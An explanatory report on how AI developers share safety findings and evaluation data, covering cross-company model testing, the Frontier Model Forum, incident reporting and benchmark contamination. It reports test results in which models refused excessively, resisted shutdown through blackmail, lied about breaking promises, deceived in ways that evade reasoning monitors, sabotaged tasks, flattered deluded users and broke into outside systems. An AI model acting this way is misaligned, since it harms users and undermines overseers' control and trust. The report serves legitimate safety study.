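In June and early July 2025, Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* reports that both companies published their results on 27 August. Each used its own internal tests, and both relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the testing. All six models were already public, so the results could not affect their release. Newer models have since replaced them, and the scores are now mostly of historical interest.

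OpenAI (2025) ran tests on four subjects:

| Subject | What the models faced | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Users who tried to extract a secret or talk the model out of its operator's rules | Both Claude models and o3 protected a password in every trial; the Claude models slightly beat o3 at keeping to the rules |
| Jailbreaks | 60 prohibited requests, each in about 20 versions | The Claude models, o3 and o4-mini mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were weaker |
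| False statements | Factual questions, with no web access | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 staged situations, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did worse |

Models' scores on false statements depend heavily on what the test rewards. On one set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. If that ratio were one to one, a model that answered all 100 questions would give 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, while a model that refused 70 would give 15 of each. The second model would mislead people less often but be much less useful. The test is almost trivial for models with web access.

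OpenAI had designed the scheming tests with Apollo Research. In one, an agent must promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool in order to get access to it, then finds that using the tool would produce a much better result. The test checks whether the agent breaks its promise and whether it lies about this afterwards. When o3 planned to lie, it usually stated the plan openly in its chain of thought. Opus 4 often deceived without using words associated with deception, which would make its reasoning harder to monitor.

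Anthropic focused on long simulated interactions. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, agents based on Claude generated thousands of conversations. A separate investigator agent examined each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each. Researchers also built some scenarios by hand.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with serious misuse, including drug synthesis and planning terrorist attacks. They often needed little more than a direct request. All the models showed some sycophancy, and some came to endorse the delusions of simulated users who seemed mentally ill. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most, typically after first disagreeing, so a test of single answers could have missed it.

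Every model would also attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down when the scenario offered a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. The Claude models succeeded more often at subtle sabotage, mainly because they were generally better at agent tasks. Adjusted for general ability, o4-mini was relatively effective at subtle sabotage. Anthropic's researchers weren't acutely worried about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control with any of the models, but they were somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

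OpenAI and Anthropic tested refusals on different kinds of requests and got different results. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused far more often than o3, while Anthropic found that o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, at about 4% of extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. These results can both be true because a model's refusal rate depends on the type of request. A model might often refuse to state a date of birth but rarely refuse an odd role-play, or the reverse.

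### Why the scores were hard to compare

A test that a company developed against its own models tends to make those models look worse than a competitor's. For example, in its test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations that its red teamers had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If testers collect 100 prompts that make the first model fail, the second will fail on only about ten of them and look ten times as safe. In practice, attacks often work on several models, so the bias is smaller than this, but it is hard to measure.

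OpenAI found almost no difference in scheming between its own models and Anthropic's, but it had developed almost all the test scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. If this favoured Claude, equal scores might mean that Claude was slightly more inclined to scheme. An average can also hide constant failure in one situation, as on Gray Swan's tracker, so OpenAI reported the number of situations in which each model never schemed.

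Differences between the companies' interfaces caused another problem. OpenAI's models accept instructions from an app's developer in a separate message, and Claude had no equivalent. To make the comparison more direct, OpenAI left that message out of one test, in which a maths tutor had to avoid giving away answers. With the message included, GPT-4.1's score rose to above 0.75 and o3's to above 0.98. Leaving it out made the comparison fairer but less representative of how customers would use OpenAI's models. Most of Anthropic's tests ran agents in a way that didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage, and some relied on a feature that OpenAI's API didn't offer to outsiders.

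When OpenAI checked the jailbreak results by hand, it concluded that most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models came from mistakes by the automatic grader. In one example, a landlord asked for help hiding his prejudice against certain tenants. Sonnet 4 refused outright, and the grader scored this as a success. Opus 4 listed lawful grounds for choosing tenants and told him to apply them equally to everyone, but the grader scored this as a failure.

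The choice of metric can magnify grading mistakes. OpenAI's main jailbreak score covers only the most harmful 10% of attempts. Suppose a model handles all 1,200 prompts safely, but the grader gives 60 of its answers the worst possible mark. If the grader's marks decide which attempts count as most harmful, those 60 will make up half of the 120 selected. The model will then score 0.5 instead of 1, although the grader was wrong only 5% of the time.

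Sometimes the scoring rule was wrong. In one conversation, an operator had told the model to speak only in poems, and a user's friend seemed to be having a severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave direct medical advice, which was the sensible response but counted as a failure.

Anthropic used Claude models to summarise and score much of its material, so the models' preferences could have influenced the results. Each company could have reduced this problem by letting the other regrade a random sample of transcripts.

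Despite these faults, the exercise gave each company tests it wouldn't have written itself. OpenAI singled out Anthropic's scenarios about spirituality, bizarre behaviour and whistleblowing. It also received outside confirmation that o3 was fairly robust. A competitor has the skill and motive to find faults in a model, but two companies that test each other may go easy on each other.

Some cross-company testing continued in 2026. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), a team that included researchers from Anthropic and UK AISI, tested frontier models as autonomous agents. They described cases in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. The study looked for dangerous behaviour across the industry, but it did not involve two companies opening their models to each other and publishing together.

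### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

A published report can't safely include a working attack on a product that people are still using. The Frontier Model Forum offers its members a private channel for such information. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director (Meserole, 2026). All member companies signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

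Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* divides what the agreement covers into three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt its training data.
- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who might be responsible.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by letting a model act autonomously.

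If Google finds a jailbreak that works on Gemini, it can send the attack to Anthropic, whose engineers can try it on Claude the same day. They don't have to reconstruct the attack from a vague public description, and the public doesn't get a copy. But a company outside the Frontier Model Forum, such as xAI or DeepSeek, may remain exposed to the same attack.

The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Its *Progress Update* adds that the sharing helped companies improve the security of their models. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for requests with both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. It planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

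The update omits how many reports members exchanged, how quickly they exchanged them and how many flaws they fixed as a result. Since the agreement is voluntary, a company could contribute little and still benefit from what others send. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone enforces it. The same commenter thought the Forum might also help because a company's lawyers may be more willing to let staff send worrying research to a few other laboratories than to publish it.

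The most widely reported use of the Forum protects the companies' business as well as the public. In April 2026, according to the commentary *Frontier Model Forum*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing methods for detecting Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. According to *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*, the smaller model can potentially reach 80% to 90% of the original's performance with much less computing. All three companies lose money to the same copiers, so they have a clear reason to cooperate. Their cooperation is weaker evidence that a company would promptly tell competitors about an embarrassing failure of its own.

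### After the Hugging Face break-in

The incidents of summer 2026 tested how well laboratories warn each other. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cyber test. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Google's incidents dated from May, but the company disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

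ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular had run the tests for both Google and Meta. Irregular said that Meta's incident involved a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Brundage and colleagues hoped that an auditor with several clients would spread good practices, but a shared contractor can also spread the same mistake.

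OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all belong to the Forum and had signed its agreement more than a year earlier. Nothing public shows whether they used the agreement to warn each other, and an accident in a contractor's test doesn't clearly fit any of its three categories. The Forum treats incident reporting as a separate process. Its slides describe reports as usually going one way, from a company to an authority, within a fixed time after the event. By contrast, Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes sharing with governments as voluntary and often informal, as when a developer briefs an agency on early red-teaming results.

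The duty to report did not work well either. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the EU, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI concludes that existing reporting systems don't reliably lead to investigations or spread the lessons across the industry.

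OpenAI's public report was much more useful to other developers. It appeared on 26 August alongside METR's investigation, about five weeks after the company disclosed the break-in. OpenAI described earlier warning signs. Agents had communicated through an internal software store in May, and in early July they had compromised it and caused an outage. OpenAI also concluded that its product guardrails would have flagged the break-in as unsafe. Other developers could then check whether their own internal tests ran without the monitoring they apply to customers.

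Several groups have since proposed a more regular exchange:

- *SAFE*, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, would take confidential reports of AI security incidents. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations led by Nvidia, proposed it on 4 August.
- *SAFA*, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set rules for how developers report incidents, among other standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it.
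- An *international pilot* for incident reports would share lessons between countries as well as companies. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed it on 28 October at a virtual leaders' meeting, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

SAFE's draft is the most detailed. Affected organisations would hear about an incident promptly, members would analyse it together without assigning blame, and no single vendor could control the findings. The exchange might then publish tests and detection rules that anyone could reuse. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, quotes the security specialist Jacob Krell, who expects the most valuable reports to be of near misses, in which an agent probes a boundary and fails. These never make the news. If agents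 get through once in 50 attempts, there are 49 failures to learn from for every breach, most of them harmless.

The main weakness of SAFE is that major developers might not join. The alliance launched in July without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026). Companies that use these developers' models could still report what their agents did, but they wouldn't have records of the training and internal tests in which the summer's incidents began.

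SAFA has almost the opposite membership. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says SAFA is modeled on FINRA, the body through which US securities brokers regulate themselves. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) adds that it would also support outside testing before release and accredit auditors. Its planners didn't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-source developers. Some people in the industry feared it would become a barrier to competitors. One person who had been involved with the Forum doubted that another body would solve the problem.

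Laboratories that work together also have to consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would create a narrow exemption for information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. At the time, the bill had little chance of passing before the end of the year.

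### Research, system cards and released tools

Developers also publish findings that anyone can use. For example, Anthropic researchers tested whether models could reason about a malicious task without being detected. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that monitoring both the reasoning and the outputs prevented this in the models of the time. Other laboratories can try the same kind of monitoring without signing an agreement, although it may not work on more capable models.

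Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so competitors quickly learn which dangers they tested for, though often not exactly how. A risk report can explain more of the reasoning, and Bowman and colleagues released theirs with two reviews, one by METR and one internal.

When a lab releases a testing tool, others can run the tests themselves. Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, explores how a model behaves in a described situation. Its companion, Bloom, starts with one behaviour that the researcher specifies, generates many scenarios, and measures how often and how severely the behaviour appears. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four behaviours on 16 models. The tool's scores correlated strongly with human judgements and reliably distinguished ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. A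 competitor who doubts a result can run the tool again with a different judge.

| Channel | Who receives the information | How fast | How detailed | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models | The tested company, then everyone | About seven weeks from the end of testing to publication in 2025 | Methods, results and sample answers | Anyone can test the public model, but not with the same safeguards relaxed |
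| Forum agreement | The six members | Not public | Can include working jailbreaks | Only the companies that receive it |
| Public incident report | Everyone | About five weeks after disclosure for the Hugging Face break-in | Sequence of events, causes and planned repairs | Investigators whom the company admits |
| System card | Everyone | Usually with the model's release | Mostly summaries | Mainly evaluators with special access |
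| Published research | Everyone | Often months | Usually methods and results | Researchers with suitable models and enough computing |
| Released tool | Everyone | When the developer chooses | The working code | Anyone who can pay to run it |

The Forum is the best of these channels for a dangerous flaw that needs a quick repair, but outsiders know the least about how well it works. Counts of how companies respond to safety findings can also miss fixes prompted by private warnings. If Microsoft fixed a flaw because Google had warned it privately, the Belfer Center's researchers would have found no documented response. The Forum could publish how many reports its members exchanged each year, the median time before a recipient tested its own model, and how many of those tests led to a fix. None of these figures would help an attacker. If the Forum also told its members how many reports each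 company had contributed, they could more easily notice a company that never contributed.

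## How evaluation datasets are shared and kept valid

A developer that receives another company's test data needs to know what the labels mean, or it may grade its own models by a standard it doesn't agree with. It also has to keep the test items out of its training data, because training on them would distort its models' scores.

### What a record contains

A record in a safety dataset starts with a prompt and the model's output. Other laboratories need the context too, such as earlier messages and the app operator's instructions to the model. They also need a label for whether the output was acceptable, a severity rating, and the rule the labeller applied.

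Suppose a homework app for children aged eight to twelve receives a question about how to sharpen a kitchen knife. The model explains how to use a whetstone and suggests asking an adult to help. Two laboratories might label this answer as follows:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Flag answers that would help someone cause serious harm | Flag answers that don't suit the product's users |
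| Label | Acceptable | Violation |
| Severity, from 0 to 4 | 0 | 1 |

Each label is correct under its own laboratory's rule. If 30 of 1,000 answers break both rules and another 50, like this one, break only B's, Laboratory A will report a violation rate of 3% and Laboratory B will report 8% for the same model. A third company that received B's labels without the rule or the context might train a filter that blocks adults from asking about knives.

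Sharing the rule helps, but people also apply the same instructions differently. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had three reviewers judge how far each of 1,000 attacks on Anthropic's models had succeeded. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

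Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance. If they agree 80% of the time and chance alone would produce 60%, kappa is 0.5. Ganguli and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.32 among the reviewers and the original attacker on a five-point scale. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's own rating raised it to 0.55. They call this poor to fair agreement.

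Using AI graders hasn't eliminated disagreement between raters. *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026), from MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs industry benchmarks, cites a study in which disagreement between evaluators over individual items accounted for 44% to 61% of the variance in safety measurements. A shared dataset is therefore more useful if it keeps every rater's label, because the recipient can then see which records are disputed.

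### Anthropic's release of 2022

In August 2022, Anthropic published a dataset of 38,961 red-team attacks, about ten times the size of a similar one then available. Over the previous months, 324 US crowdworkers had held open-ended conversations with the company's models and tried to make them say harmful things. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

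Each record has the full conversation, the model's size and type, the worker's rating and short description of their plan, and an anonymous worker ID. It also has a harmlessness score from an automatic grader. A random 1,000 records have topic tags. Anthropic didn't release the grader, so outsiders can use its scores but can't use it to score new conversations. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately let the workers decide what counted as harmful, so the records don't include a rule for it.

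The worker numbers matter because about 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template, changing only a word or two. If a researcher splits the records at random to train and test a filter, near-copies of the same attack will end up in both sets, and the filter will look better than it is. Putting all of a worker's attacks in the same set avoids most of this overlap.

The dataset also has gaps. Anthropic's own staff had got harmful answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but this type of attack doesn't appear in the published data. None of the attacks concerned computer code either, although the models' training data included some code.

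Other developers could reuse the prompts more easily than the labels. When Meta built Llama Guard, a model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, its researchers took opening prompts from Anthropic's dataset and discarded the original replies. They generated new replies with a Meta model and had their own red team label both the prompts and the replies under Meta's categories.

Releases since 2025 include fixed datasets, such as METR's MALT transcripts, and tools that generate new cases, such as Anthropic's Petri and Bloom. A developer that trains a monitor on MALT needs other transcripts to test the monitor. Anyone using Petri or Bloom can generate cases that no model has been trained or tested on.

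### How leaked questions inflate a score

Test questions get into training data because developers collect enormous amounts of text from the web, where people post and discuss the questions. If a model truly solves a share *a* of a test, a share *f* of the items has leaked, and the model solves a share *b* of those, its score is

S = (1 − f)a + fb.

With a = 60%, f = 20% and b = 95%, the score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%. The leaks add seven points, enough to rank the model above a better one that solves 64% of the test without any leaks.

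Leaked test items can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on what the test measures. Leaked answers to a test of dangerous knowledge make a model look more dangerous, which might lead a company to add safeguards it doesn't need. Leaked items from a test of refusals make a model look safer, because it may have learned to refuse those particular requests and little else. The second error is worse, since it could lead a company to release a model with weak safeguards.

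A developer can check for leaked test questions by searching its training data for their text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes the 50-character strings that begin at successive words of a question and measures what percentage appear in the data. It labels the question clean if fewer than 20% appear, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. The developer can then calculate the model's score from the clean questions alone.

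Text matching misses reworded questions, as *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes, so the share of questions that match is a minimum estimate of the share that leaked. Missing reworded questions is a serious problem because they can also raise scores. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, reports experiments in which altered copies of test items raised scores almost as much as clean training data on the same subject.

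Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data. They can try to infer from the model's word probabilities whether it has seen a question, but *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations that found these signals weak in modern models.

Agents can also cheat by finding the questions and answers online during the test, even if the underlying model finished training before the test existed. Evaluators have to block the relevant sites or read the agent's search logs.

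### Canary strings and fresh questions

A canary string is a long random code that a test's creators put in every file of the test. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. Anyone else can check whether a finished model can reproduce the code, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. If it can, it has almost certainly trained on a document containing the code, though not necessarily on the test itself. The model may still have seen the questions even if it can't reproduce the code, because people copy them to other websites without it.

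A canary also depends on developers filtering for it properly. OpenAI found in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests marked with a canary, had got into GPT-4's training data. It left BIG-bench out of its published results.

Testing models on new questions of the same kind gives more direct evidence of contamination. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote more than 1,000 problems to match the style and difficulty of a public test of school mathematics. Some models' accuracy fell by as much as 8 percentage points on the new problems, while many of the leading models showed little sign of having memorised the old ones. So contamination can be large for one model and negligible for another on the same test, and subtracting a standard amount from every score wouldn't correct for it.

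Such a comparison needs enough questions to distinguish a real gap from chance. If a model solves about 60% of each version and each has 200 questions, a gap of up to nearly 10 points could be chance, so the seven-point inflation in the earlier example would be hard to detect. The new questions might also be harder than the old ones, so it helps to compare their difficulty by giving both versions to people, or to models that finished training before the old test came out.

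A held-out test set, which the evaluator never publishes, should stay valid longer than a published one. Scale AI has built a test of difficult programming tasks, some from public software and some from private companies' code. GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks and about 15% of the private ones. Memorisation may explain part of the gap, but the private tasks could also have been harder.

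### How MLCommons runs a test it doesn't reveal

MLCommons has written about 24,000 prompts per language for its safety benchmark, AILuminate, across twelve categories of hazard. Half are public practice prompts, which developers can use to improve their systems, and the other half are private and used for the official test. Anyone can download a demonstration set of 1,200 practice prompts.

The official test works like this:

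1. MLCommons makes an agreement with the company that runs the model, because thousands of harmful requests from an ordinary account would trigger the company's abuse detection.
2. It sends the hidden prompts and collects the answers.
3. A group of AI models, tuned for the purpose, decides which answers break MLCommons' written standard.
4. MLCommons compares the number of violations with those of several fairly small open models, and turns the result into grades.
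5. It publishes an overall grade and one for each hazard.

*MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (insideHPC, 2024) reports that no model in the first round had prior exposure to the prompts or access to the grading models. Keeping the graders secret matters too, because a developer with a copy could train a model to exploit their quirks.

Comparing results on the two halves also measures overfitting, where a system does better on the practice prompts than on new ones. With 12,000 prompts in each half and a violation rate of about 10%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.8 percentage points. A larger gap would suggest that the developer had tuned its system to the practice prompts, if the two halves are equally difficult.

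MLCommons can't keep its hidden prompts fully secret when it tests a model through a company's own interface, because the prompts pass through that company's computers. Under the agreement in step 1, the company also knows which traffic belongs to the test. A dishonest company could save the prompts or switch on stricter filters during the test. MLCommons could look for stricter filters by sending a few of the prompts from ordinary accounts, too few to trigger a ban, and comparing the answers.

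MLCommons isn't fully independent of AI developers either. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists contributors from Meta, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, as well as academics and an official from the EU's AI Office. The companies' involvement probably makes them more willing to accept the results, but it is also a reason to keep the people who choose hidden prompts separate from those who train models.

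Some evidence suggests that the design is better than most. MLCommons reports that BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, gave AILuminate 75 out of 100 for longevity, while the median for the 26 benchmarks it assessed was 5. MLCommons has an obvious interest in quoting that comparison, but the gap is large enough that AILuminate would still be above the median even if the scoring changed considerably.

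A hidden test can still be too easy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when the prompts included jailbreak attempts.

### Questions too dangerous to publish

A test of whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon could itself teach someone how to make one. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) addresses this risk with proxy questions, which cover precursors to hazardous information, components of it and closely related knowledge. The benchmark excludes anything sensitive or subject to export controls. A similar test for safe-cracking might ask how combination locks work, but not how to open a particular safe.

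The result was 4,157 expert-written multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They cost more than $200,000 to develop, or at least $48 each. Anyone can run the test, but part of the score may come from guessing. With four options per question, random guessing gets about 25% right. If a model gets some questions right without guessing and guesses at random on the rest, the share it gets right without guessing is about (S − 0.25)/0.75, where S is its score. For a score of 40%, that share is about 20%.

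A high score also does not prove that a model could help with a weapon, which would require it to put the pieces together and solve practical problems. A low score can mislead too. WMDP was designed partly as a target for *unlearning*, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Because the questions are public, a developer could suppress the answers to them and leave related, more dangerous knowledge intact. The score would then fall to about 25% without making the model much safer.

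*ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, uses a version of WMDP with 3,668 questions, 12% fewer than the original WMDP paper describes. Two laboratories that both report a "WMDP score" may therefore have run different tests, so they should also state which version they used.

Some questions have no safe proxy, so their owners can share them only with vetted researchers. The owner checks each researcher's identity, has them sign an agreement, and records who received which copy. This works while the group is small and careful, but Meta's LLaMA weights leaked despite vetting, and a file of questions is far easier to copy.

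The owner of a dataset can avoid handing out copies by running the test where the data is held. NIST (2026) launched such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on unseen data in a closed environment. Data owners get measurements of leading models without running the test themselves, and developers can compare their models with others on the same data. The first three tasks are in image analysis, so it is not yet clear that the programme can handle dangerous knowledge.

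This arrangement requires the developer to trust someone else with its model, a problem that secure enclaves are meant to solve. In April 2026, CAISI also signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating models without exposing them or their training data, according to AgentScout's *NIST CAISI Partners with OpenMined for Secure AI Evaluation Methods* (2026).

### Personal details in conversations

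Real conversations make the most realistic test cases, but users may have written about their health, their employer or someone who never used the product. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers clearer terms than most users get. It told them that it might publish their conversations without their names, and warned them not to include personal information about themselves.

Personal details still got into the dataset. Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attacks meant to extract such details from the models. The model had invented some of the details, including an address that didn't exist, but others were hard to check. The researchers used a program to search for patterns, such as the format of a phone number or social security number, and removed every conversation it flagged. They acknowledged that the program could remove harmless text and miss some personal details.

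Even a good filter can miss many personal details in a large dataset. If 5% of 100,000 conversations contain personal details and the filter catches 99% of those, 50 will get through. A search for fixed formats also misses facts that identify someone indirectly, such as being the only dentist on a small island.

Developers can ask users for permission to share their conversations, or have someone write a new conversation with the same kind of request but different facts. Rewriting protects people better than blacking out names, and it may also produce a better test. A message full of blanks looks like part of a dataset, so a model may recognise that it is being tested.

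### Material that testers may not hold

Sexual images of children can be illegal to make or possess even for someone trying to prevent them, so permission doesn't remove the legal risk. In *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child abuse, advises companies to test lawful content and behaviour that are close to the illegal kind. It acknowledges that this limits what the tests can reveal. Companies have to report any illegal material a test produces by accident to the authorities, so they need a procedure before testing starts. The coalition has created a standard form for telling police that the material came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim.

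Laboratories therefore can't exchange these outputs as they do other red-team data, but they can share methods, lawful prompts and counts. Counts need to be reported with the number of attempts. The coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts (a rate of 50%) mean something very different from 500 in 10 million (0.005%).

Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies in Britain were legally blocked from testing whether a model could produce child abuse material, or faced significant legal risk if they did. Since 29 June 2026, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has let ministers make regulations creating a legal defence for testers the government authorises. The power also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. The act doesn't protect any testers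 until ministers make those regulations. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation and withdraw it. The government also planned a group of experts to prevent leaks and look after testers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

In the United States, Arkansas exempts this kind of testing from its possession law, but the exemption doesn't protect testers from stricter federal laws. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn describes red teamers as working "with one hand tied behind their backs" and calls for a narrow federal safe harbour. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks state lawmakers to protect good-faith prevention work, but according to Pfefferkorn, state laws alone wouldn't be enough.

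### When to replace a shared set

Once a developer trains a model on an evaluation dataset, that dataset can no longer measure how the model handles new cases. A fully public test may therefore stay valid for only one generation of models, which can be a few months. Developers can promise not to train on it, but MLCommons notes that even companies with such policies have trouble keeping test data out of their huge training sets.

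A hidden set lasts longer, and the earlier formula for how much leaks add to the score, f(b − a), gives a rough idea of how long. If the model solves 95% of leaked items and 60% of the rest, the evaluator has to replace leaked items before they make up about 5.7% of the set to keep the error below two points. If 1% of the original items leak each month, the set reaches that share in five to six months. Evaluators rarely know the leak rate, so they have to watch for the effects of leaks.

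A set can also wear out without any leaks, because models improve. MLCommons plans to replace prompts when measurements show that they have stopped working, and not at fixed dates. It bases this on item response theory, a method also used for school and medical exams. In a common version, the chance that a model handles a prompt safely is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − d))),

where θ is the model's overall level of safety, d is the prompt's difficulty and k is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. With k = 1 and d = 0, models at levels 1 and 2 pass 73% and 88% of the time, so the prompt distinguishes them well. Models at levels 5 and 6 pass 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and the same prompt reveals almost nothing about which is safer.

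Replacement prompts have to cover the same hazards at a similar range of difficulty, or a change in the score might only reflect a change in the test. An evaluator can check this by running some of the old prompts and the new ones on the same models. MLCommons plans to recalculate the balance of the whole set whenever it adds or removes prompts.

It wants more people to write prompts, including volunteers from its member organisations and members of the public whose identity it has checked. This would make the prompts more varied, but a volunteer who works for a developer would know some of the hidden prompts. If the volunteer wrote 1% of the set and the developer trained on all of those prompts, the score in the example would rise by only 0.35 points. Limiting how many prompts any one company's staff can write would keep the error small.

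Developers can run prompts retired from the official test on each new model to check that an old weakness hasn't returned, as OpenAI does with earlier jailbreaks.

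## Arguments for and against sharing with the whole industry

The WMDP questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, and any developer can use them for free. If five developers had each written their own, they would have spent about $1 million in total, and their scores would not have been comparable. Sharing also lets a developer check its model for a weakness found in another's, which is useful because attacks often work on several models. Small and new developers gain the most, since they may have no biologist to write the questions and no red team.

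Some repetition is useful because two laboratories that independently reach the same result provide better evidence than one. But they have to share their results to find out that they agree.

### Why laboratories share too little

Economists call a published dataset a public good because any number of laboratories can use it without using it up, and its maker can't easily charge them. Suppose a dataset costs 10 to make and is worth 4 to each of five laboratories. It is worth 20 to the industry, but a laboratory that built it alone would lose 6. In general, if a dataset costs *c* and is worth *v* to each of *n* laboratories, a laboratory acting alone builds it only if *v* > *c*, while the industry as a whole gains whenever *nv* > *c*.

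*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that most of the cost of safety research comes at the start and much of the benefit goes to others, so companies probably do too little exploratory work.

If each of the four rivals uses the dataset to improve its product and takes 0.5 worth of business from the maker, the maker's loss grows from 6 to 8. The rivals gain the business the maker loses, so the dataset is still worth 20 to the industry. This rivalry also discourages laboratories from sharing datasets they already have. A laboratory would build a dataset that cost only 3, because it is worth 4 to that laboratory, but giving it away would then cost 2 in lost business.

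Competition can also encourage spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. In this setup, competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may still invest too little, because it isn't fully paid for the benefits its safety work creates. Tsoy's model doesn't cover sharing, but a company that competes on safety seems to have more reason both to do safety research and to keep it private.

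Three arrangements could change these incentives:

- *Joint funding.* If all five laboratories pay 2, each gains 2. A laboratory that refuses to pay but still gets the dataset gains 4, so each has a reason to let the others pay. The fund could survive two refusals, since the other three would pay about 3.3 each for something worth 4. After a third refusal, the remaining two would have to pay 5 each and would lose money.
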